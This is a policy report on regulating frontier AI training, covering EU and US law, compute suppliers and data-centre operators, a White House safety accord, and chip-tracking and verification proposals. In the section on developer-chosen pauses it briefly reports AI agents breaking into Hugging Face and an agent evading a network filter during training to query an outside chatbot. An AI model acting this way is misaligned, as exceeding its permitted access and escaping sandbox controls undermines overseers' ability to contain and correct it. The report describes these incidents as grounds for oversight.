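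There is some evidence that AI rules have influence beyond the jurisdictions that adopt them. Most of the leading American developers voluntarily signed the EU's code of practice. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill separate from the state's enacted frontier law, would treat a developer as compliant if it agreed to follow the EU's safety and security requirements. Within the US, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

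Companies have also changed products to regain access to a single country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service within a month, after adding an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. These changes met most of Italy's demands, but the form was only for Europeans.

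Developers usually have a financial reason to stay in Europe. If the company in the example earns 20% of its $20 billion there, leaving would cost it $4 billion in sales a year, nearly seven times the largest possible fine. Even a company with only 5% of its sales in Europe would lose $1 billion. The lost profit would be smaller, and a company short of chips could use the freed computing power to serve customers elsewhere. Still, as long as compliance means tests and paperwork, few developers would leave a market of 450 million people to avoid it.

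Developers often delay releasing their products in the EU. Google left the EU out when it expanded its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023, and added it two months later. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in early 2025, more than two months after its American release. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release an image-handling version of its Llama model in the EU, and a year later it refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Data protection law was probably the main reason for the delays, so they are weak evidence of how the AI Act's duties affect developers. They do show that a company can finish a model, earn money from it in the United States and decide about Europe later.

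That option weakens the EU's leverage over market access most in the cases that worry safety researchers. A company that thinks its newest model is valuable mainly for speeding up its own research loses no European sales by keeping it in-house. The EU would have to wait to impose its demands until the company released that model or a successor. A rule that depends on sales works well for requiring tests of a chatbot before millions of people use it, but the EU can't use such a rule to block the training run in Texas.

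The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Newsit notes that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen the dispute. The US can respond to a European fine with tariffs or, in principle, with limits on chip exports. The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI compute and imports nearly all its advanced AI chips, so the Commission may enforce the AI Act less strictly than the law allows.

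## Actors that control compute but have no duty over how it is used

Many companies and governments could stop a training run but have no legal duty to consider whether it is safe. The European Union is in the opposite position, with the strictest law on frontier models but little of the compute that developers need to train them.

### Who could stop a run

The table lists the main actors that control compute. The times are rough estimates of how soon an actor's refusal would affect a developer, assuming the actor wants to refuse and no court intervenes.

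| Actor | What it could stop | How soon | Main legal duties | Duty about the safety of frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | New EUV machines; parts and service for old ones | Years for new machines, weeks or months for service | Dutch and US export licences | None |
| TSMC | Advanced processors and most packaging | Months, and only for new chips | US licence rules for foundries, Taiwanese export permits | None |
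| HBM makers (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | Memory for AI chips | Months, and only for new chips | US export controls on memory | None |
| Nvidia | Chip sales, spare parts, software updates | Weeks, for the next delivery | Export licences, checks on buyers | None for customers' models |
| Data-centre owner | Access to the building and its power | Hours | Building and environmental rules, the lease | None |
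| Data-centre operator | A customer's access to the chips | Minutes | Export checks on some foreign customers, the service contract | None |
| Utility or grid operator | Power from the grid | Minutes for a running site, years for a new one | Reliability, fair prices, equal treatment | None |
| Developer | Its own run | Minutes | AI laws of the EU and some US states | Yes, mainly to test and report |
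| US government | Chip exports, sites on its territory, access to a model | Hours or days by order | The Constitution and its own statutes | None |
| Host state | Imports, building permits, local power | The same day, if its law allows | Its own law, trade agreements | None, unless it legislates |

ASML, TSMC and the memory makers could do enormous damage to the industry but could hardly affect a training run already under way, because its chips are already installed. The data centre operator is much better placed to stop a run, because it can cut off one customer in minutes and knows how many chips that customer is using. A utility could act just as fast, except at sites that make their own power, but it would also cut off everyone else in the data centre.

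American operators have twice come close to having a duty over how their compute is used. President Biden's 2023 order required owners of the largest clusters to report them, until Trump revoked it. In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finalised the rule when Trump took office a year later.

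Congress has regulated some data centres, but for reasons other than controlling how their compute is used. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 set standards for uptime, energy use and protection against disasters and cyberattacks at sites that serve federal agencies, according to Straight Arrow News' *Federal data center rules expire in September* (2026). The act was due to expire in September 2026, and Congress wasn't working on a replacement.

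### Where the law leaves gaps

**Suppliers** have duties about where a chip goes and, for some exports, who will use it. Even BIS's long list of conditions for H200 sales to China doesn't require a buyer to test its models for safety, and those conditions don't apply to sales within the United States.

Chipmakers can restrict how customers use their products, and Nvidia has done so for commercial reasons. In 2017 it changed the licence for the driver software of its GeForce gaming cards to forbid most use in data centres, which pushed commercial customers towards its more expensive chips.

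**Developers** can fall outside a law's threshold, territory or market trigger. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the American one. A month later Italy's data protection authority asked the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek had already published the model's weights, so anyone in Italy could download them and run the model without dealing with the company. The AI Act's duties for such models began only in August 2025, and under them the Commission would have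 to designate a model like V3 individually before the systemic-risk rules applied.

**Military and security work** is often exempt. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that also sells the underlying model to civilians keeps its duties for that model, so the exclusion matters most when a developer trains a model only for a ministry. European armed forces are already customers of AI developers, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral. California's law has a narrower exception, which applies only where the law strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

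The US government has also pressed a developer to drop restrictions it had set for itself. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, he threatened to cancel its $200 million contract and to compel it to comply under emergency law, as Copp and Duncan report in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*.

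The government instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for vendors that could endanger military systems, and banned its products across the government. Some defence contractors stopped using Claude, according to early reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

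On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. The dispute was about military use of a finished model and has no direct bearing on training, but the ruling suggests that American courts will let the government treat a developer's safety limits as a product defect.

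**Governments whose licence decides who gets access** have no duty to the foreigners who depend on it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying the order covered its own foreign employees. Officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it hadn't received a detailed written justification. It switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

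National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his staff had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. For 18 days, the US government exercised something close to a power to license the model's use, although Congress has passed no safety standard for the government to apply.

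A German hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access overnight, and the German government would have had no right to a warning or a hearing. Political declarations don't create such rights. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a statement on AI supply chains, governments affirm a "shared commitment" to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, which is too general to give any of them a right to another's chips or models.

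### Pauses that developers chose

Developers themselves imposed the best-known interruptions to frontier training in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

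On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

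These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop quickly and will accept some losses to do so. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. No authority had to approve the restart, and outsiders couldn't easily have confirmed that training had stopped.

A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up an earlier pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would no longer stop unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer that pauses alone loses time to rivals that may be less careful, so a voluntary pause is least likely when competition is closest.

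### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises to:

1. monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as after release, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
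2. have an internal team check that these controls work and fix any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

The first promise goes further than most laws on frontier models because it applies while a model is still in training. But if the auditor finds a serious fault, the company only has to make sure it is fixed. The accord doesn't require the company to stop the run.

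Each company also picks its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly and agree on standards, but the accord provides no penalty for breaking its commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard stresses that it is not a new law.

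The accord adds no duties for data centre operators over their tenants' training runs. Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI all control large amounts of compute, but their commitments cover only the models they train themselves, and Nvidia made no promise about what its customers do with its chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which run data centres for other developers, didn't sign.

Since then the government has mostly organised itself and set dates. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces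 AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the report is due around 1 February 2027.

The task force met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. According to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance by the January date. As of 4 December none of these deadlines had passed, so it was too early to say whether the companies would meet them, but the fixed dates make it easier to notice if they don't.

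American presidents have relied on such promises before. By July 2024, 16 companies had accepted the Biden administration's voluntary commitments on safety, testing and transparency, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. In March 2026 large technology companies signed a pledge to pay the full cost of the power infrastructure their data centres need. State and federal utility regulators can write parts of that pledge into electricity rates, but no federal agency has comparable power over AI safety. But IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

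### Can general law fill the gap?

Companies with no duties under AI law must still obey the law that applies to every business. Lawyers have already used several parts of it against technology companies, though rarely over anything like a training run.

Contracts are the quickest tool. Cloud companies' terms usually forbid illegal or harmful use and let the company suspend a customer. Amazon used its terms to remove the social network Parler from its servers in January 2021 over violent posts, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

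An operator could add a contract clause requiring safety tests before a large training run. If the developer skipped the tests, the operator would have the right to stop the run but no duty to do so. It would have good reasons not to, since a frontier developer may be its largest customer and could sue if the operator got the facts wrong.

**Negligence** law lets people sue a company whose failure to take reasonable care harmed them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She also sued Google, which she accused of supplying part of the product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, including those against Google, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. A supplier of AI technology can therefore face a serious lawsuit over another company's product.

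A company that only rents out chips is harder to sue. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the Islamic State use their services like anyone else. That case concerned a terrorism statute, but a chip-rental company would make much the same argument, and it would be more convincing if the company knew nothing about the customer's model. So the law may give these companies a reason not to examine what their customers train. A negligence claim also requires that someone has already been harmed, so it comes too late to stop a dangerous training run.

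Consumer protection law is more flexible. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for an injured customer to sue. In 2021 it accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition, and the settlement required the company to delete the models it had built from their pictures. The same power might help enforce the accord, which the commission's chairman helps oversee. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its model, the commission could treat the claim as deceptive. A company that makes vague promises, or none, faces less risk of enforcement.

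**Securities law** protects investors. In 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle charges that it hadn't told them how much of the growth in its gaming sales came from people mining cryptocurrency. This is one of the few cases in which a regulator has penalised a chipmaker over matters related to its customers' use of the chips, but the charges concerned disclosure, and Nvidia remained free to sell to miners. Anthropic will have similar disclosure duties if it goes ahead with its planned stock market listing. Investors might then learn of a safety failure that could hurt the share price, but disclosure duties wouldn't prevent the company from continuing to take a risk it had disclosed.

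### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act gives the president much more direct control over industry. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several powers that people often confuse. Biden's reporting duty for AI developers rested on the act's power to collect information. Another power lets the government have its own orders filled first, which it does routinely in defence procurement. A third lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used this third power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and has rarely used it since.

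Other presidents have invoked the act to keep gas and electricity flowing to California and to speed up production of baby formula, as AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) recounts. Trump's uses in 2026 have also been meant to increase supply:

- In April he issued two determinations to support power grids and large energy projects, according to War on the Rocks' *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* (2026).
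- In June he let munitions makers cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid, as Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* describes.
- In October he opened the way for federal money for oil production and refining, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

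Carrying out Hegseth's threat against Anthropic would have been a new use of the act. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that the government had never used it to make a company supply a product the company considered unsafe or to dictate a company's terms of service. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the idea within days, when it turned to the supply-chain designation.

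A president might be able to stop a training run by using the act's power to allocate facilities to assign the data centre's chips to other work. The wording is broad enough, but he would have to argue that this promotes national defence, and the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of vast powers drawn from vague statutes. That was one of its reasons for striking down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. An order to train a model differently would be even harder to defend. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks like a new product, and existing regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply.

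Still, a developer that defied an order would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply first and ask a court for relief, which might come within days. The president may not need a strong case for a short emergency, but would need one for a lasting rule on how companies train models.

The government can also declare an emergency over a foreign threat, as Trump did on 26 August 2026 for foreign-made equipment in the power grid. His order lets the Energy Department block purchases and set conditions on equipment already in operation if it has links to certain foreign entities and poses a security risk. According to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026), the resulting rules are likely to affect some data-centre operators. The department could therefore interrupt a site's power supply because of a Chinese transformer, but not because of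 the model being trained there.

### Should suppliers and operators have duties?

The case for regulating operators is that there are few of them and they know who is renting 100,000 chips and since when. They can also act during the 145 days of a run, whereas a regulator that relies on the developer may find out afterwards. Operators abroad already have to collect much of this information for BIS's rule on remote access. Governments have placed similar duties on banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Banks file millions of these reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up, but frontier-size runs are rare enough that an official could look into every one.

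An operator mostly knows how much compute a customer uses, and it can't tell whether the customer has tested its model for dangerous capabilities. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's code and data, which are trade secrets. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also develop their own models, and Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it. If the law made such a company responsible for judging whether a training run is safe, the company could delay a rival's model and claim that the law required it.

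Mistakes would be expensive too. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, stopping the run in the example for a week would waste

100,000 × 168 hours × $2.50 = $42 million

of computing time. An operator liable for that sum would hardly ever stop a run. One that was liable for any harm the model caused, and protected from its customer's claims, would stop too many.

A reporting duty on data-centre operators would give the state a second source of information about OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, but not about Google, Meta and SpaceX, which train models in their own data centres. Some developers might also choose to build their own sites so that no other company could report on them.

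Most of these problems come from asking operators to judge safety, and a narrower duty would avoid many of them. Above a certain size, the operator would report who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long, and it would have to carry out a lawful order to stop. A public authority would compare the report with what the developer had declared and decide whether to intervene. The operator would have little discretion to abuse, and a developer wrongly stopped could take the authority to court. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't give anyone the power to order a stop.

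The case for extending such duties to chipmakers is much weaker. Nvidia could report its largest sales, but its buyers often decide who will use the chips after the sale. TSMC and ASML cannot refuse one developer without delaying the others.

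## Proposals to track chips and verify agreements

A sales report from Nvidia goes out of date as soon as the buyer moves the chips or rents them to someone else. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to track chips after delivery, and some would also limit what the chips can do.

| Proposal | Contents of the record | Who would keep it | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
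| Chip register | Serial number, type, owner and site of each chip | A national or international agency | Investigation of the last owner, no more chips |
| Location check | Which chip replied to which server, and how fast | The chipmaker or an export authority | Site visit, no more chips |
| Operator reports | Customer, number of chips, hours, declared purpose | A regulator or auditor | Order to stop the run, sanctions |
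| Limits built into chips | Connections to other chips, samples of memory | A secure processor beside the chip | The chip refuses the task or stops working |

### A register from the fab onward

TSMC already counts every wafer, so a register could list each advanced chip before it leaves the factory. Every later owner would report selling, moving or scrapping the chip, much as aircraft owners do. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a registry of unique chip numbers as the first phase of chip controls, followed by records of custody and random audits.

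Random audits need surprisingly few checks. An inspector picks serial numbers from the entries for a site and asks the operator to produce those chips. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them,

**chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 5% of the chips in a site's register are missing, an inspector who checks 60 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If 1% are missing, the same chance takes about 300 checks. The hard part is getting the inspector into the building and making sure that each chip inspected is the one in the register.

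A recent case shows why it matters who keeps the register. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the same generation as the B200, in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose who buys its chips. With access to a register, his officials could have looked up the owner themselves.

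A new register would also miss the chips that smugglers have already brought into China. To include existing chips, governments would have to rely on owners' declarations and then inspect the sites.

### Checking location by signal delay

Inspectors can't visit every site often, so several proposals would have chips confirm their location over the internet. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal and measures how long the chip takes to answer with a message that proves its identity.

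No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

**greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, and a server in Singapore receives its reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways and cannot exceed the speed of light. It is probably within 500 km, since light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km in a millisecond. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

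A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. A congested network or an indirect cable route could delay a reply from Johor to 30 milliseconds, which is also enough time for a reply from Shanghai. The authority would have to try again, use other servers or send someone to check. It is also hard to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could rule out a location across the border only if the reply took less than a millisecond.

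Strictly speaking, the check locates the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats protecting this key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could give a false location. A chip that is broken, switched off or disconnected doesn't reply, so the authority also needs a register of the chips it should hear from. The check also doesn't show who is using a chip or for what, so a chip in Johor that a company in Beijing rents would still pass.

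### What Nvidia introduced in November 2026

In December 2025 Nvidia presented its monitoring software for data centres as an optional service and said its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence.

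The customer installs a small program on its servers that sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from server data and signal delay. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, customers use the system to produce evidence for BIS audits, but it has no built-in GPS or remote switch and doesn't report smugglers automatically.

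Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half the capacity of Google's Omaha site, and less than a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China. The identity check works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. This limitation may be fixable, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks with H100s.

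Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia hasn't disclosed what happens to a neocloud that refuses to cooperate. The obvious sanction is to withhold the next shipment, which would matter a great deal to a company that rents out the latest chips.

### The bills in Congress

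Nvidia made its announcement days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in Congress, where several bills on chips were pending:

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, and reports of suspected diversion | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress more oversight, restrict remote access | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
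| Match Act | Have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, then impose US controls on their companies | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear authority over chips that customers use remotely | Passed the House in January, stalled in the Senate |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report illegal exports | Passed the Senate in May |

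The last lawmaker who had to approve the first three measures did so on 3 December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measures will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but at that point both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. The administration had commented on the three measures in November without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Nvidia also succeeded at this stage in 2025, when it led the lobbying that removed an earlier chip measure from the defence bill.

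The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method largely to the Commerce Department, which could accept software like Nvidia's or require something harder for customers to tamper with. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 also directs the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

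The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act needs no new technology. It would give informants 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claims, including those about how a company trains its models.

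### Privacy, sabotage and trust

Monitoring software can show where a foreign company keeps its machines and how busy they are. That information is sensitive for a bank or a ministry, and Fleet Intelligence sends it to Nvidia, an American company. Supporters can answer that a location check needs to reveal only a chip's general location, and that Nvidia has published the program's code so customers can see what it collects. But customers can't learn from the code what happens to the data afterwards.

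Nvidia's best-known objection is that hackers could also use a remote kill switch. When some policymakers suggested such switches in 2025, the company replied that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a strong argument against a kill switch but a weak one against a location check, because a server that times a chip's reply gains no control over the chip. Foreign customers may still fear that location checks will lead to kill switches. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models overnight, and a kill switch in the chips would let the US government shut off every model that runs on them.

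Tracking could also drive customers away. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against it, but the company no longer expects revenue from advanced chips in China, so customers in Southeast Asia matter more. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, worries about "vilifying an entire region" and about delays for honest customers. Yet he would gladly install the software if it helped his customers get approval. That is probably the best reply to the objection, because tracking is less of a burden to a buyer than a refused licence.

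An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's own product makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it is still fair to call it untested, at least against a government determined to deceive the system.

### Reports on what chips do

Location checks don't show what the chips are doing. US law already requires some checks on customers, and Belfield proposes that American companies also report their large data centres, frontier training runs and large jobs for foreign customers. Later, auditors would receive anonymous usage reports. In one version, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. The authorities would halt undeclared runs and could punish both the developer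 and the data centre.

Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter method, compute accounting, in which an operator proves that too few hours are left for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

about 8% of the total, so the operator has to account for more than 92% of the year. A cautious inspector would assume that a secret run could reach full speed, which raises this to 97%. For the European threshold of 10²⁵, it would be 99.7%. Low thresholds are therefore much harder to verify, and inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at every site in a country.

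The inspectors also have to check that the declared work matches what the chips did. They could repeat a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such data centre exists yet. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption alone would reveal a mismatch if a state were trying to hide it.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Suppose 128 chips serve 10,000 users, each of whom receives 100 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token. The group then sends out 4 megabytes a second. In standard training, it would have to exchange a correction for every parameter after each batch. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes:

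200,000 megabytes ÷ 4 megabytes per second = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours per batch.

A cap on outside traffic would leave a chatbot working normally but make a large training run too slow to be practical. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the customer's code. The cap would be less effective against training methods that exchange less data.

### Limits inside the hardware

A more ambitious proposal, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would put a secure processor beside the AI chip inside the server. The processor would save samples of the AI chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. A sealed case would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

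Such a limit would work during a run, without waiting for a court or the police, but a false alarm would take effect just as quickly. It could destroy a chip worth perhaps $30,000 and interrupt everything that depends on it. Few operators would accept that risk unless the law or their supplier forced them to. Whoever could change the rules in the secure processor would also have much of the power that critics fear in a kill switch.

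### Two designs for an international agreement

Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because a hidden site is hard to find, many small sites may be able to work as one, and chips come from a narrow supply chain. Governments would first establish where the chips are, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the fabs. Cameras or devices on the chips would then show whether any had left. After that, inspectors would rule out sites that can't support a large training run and check the rest with the methods above.

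They think countries could verify many agreements fairly soon if they let inspectors in, since a physical visit can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Most of the technical methods still need years of research. Their report explicitly assumes that governments badly want an agreement, which is a strong assumption.

Belfield focuses more on why a country would join an agreement. His proposal draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have given up nuclear weapons. Countries would first regulate frontier training at home, with risk assessments before a run and perhaps official approval. An International AI Agency would then check their rules and share the benefits of AI among its members. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could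 import the most advanced chips.

This gives the agency a sanction that most international bodies lack, but it works best against countries that import chips and do little frontier training. Nobody could easily cut off the United States, which has most of the compute and designs most of the chips. Belfield expects the structure to take years or decades to build.

### How far the comparison with uranium goes

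Like enriched uranium, chips have both peaceful and dangerous uses and are hard to make, and their suppliers can demand inspections in return for providing them. Chips may be easier to control at the source. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies. Inspectors can also count chips one by one, whereas they have to weigh and sample the gas and powder at a uranium plant.

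The comparison between chips and uranium is weaker once they have been used. Inspectors can find particles from enrichment on a wall years later, but a chip carries no lasting trace of the models it has trained. A bomb uses up its uranium, whereas chips can be reused for another training run and the trained model can be copied without limit.

Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly stable threshold based on physics. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and the number of chips needed for a training run depends on the time available and the software. At 40% of peak performance, about 8,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, but 4,000 could do it in two, and better software would lower both numbers.

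The IAEA's history supports tracking the material as well as the buildings. Its inspectors in Iraq mostly visited declared sites, and the full extent of the country's secret weapons programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider access rights in many countries.

The biggest difference is political. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and its compulsory inspections apply only to the others. An AI agreement that similarly exempted the United States and China would leave about 82% of the world's AI compute uninspected. A closer model is the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side's inspectors visited the other's bases and counted its missiles.

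### Whose consent an agreement needs

The United States and China would have to agree, since they would be the main countries inspected. China's consent would also be needed to register chips where they are made. A register that begins at TSMC would miss Huawei chips made in Chinese fabs, and only Beijing can let inspectors into those fabs.

Taiwan would have to admit inspectors to TSMC, or at least share the company's production records. China would probably object to Taiwan signing as a state, but Taiwan could take part without doing so. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants in Taiwan, which isn't a member, under an arrangement that includes the United States.

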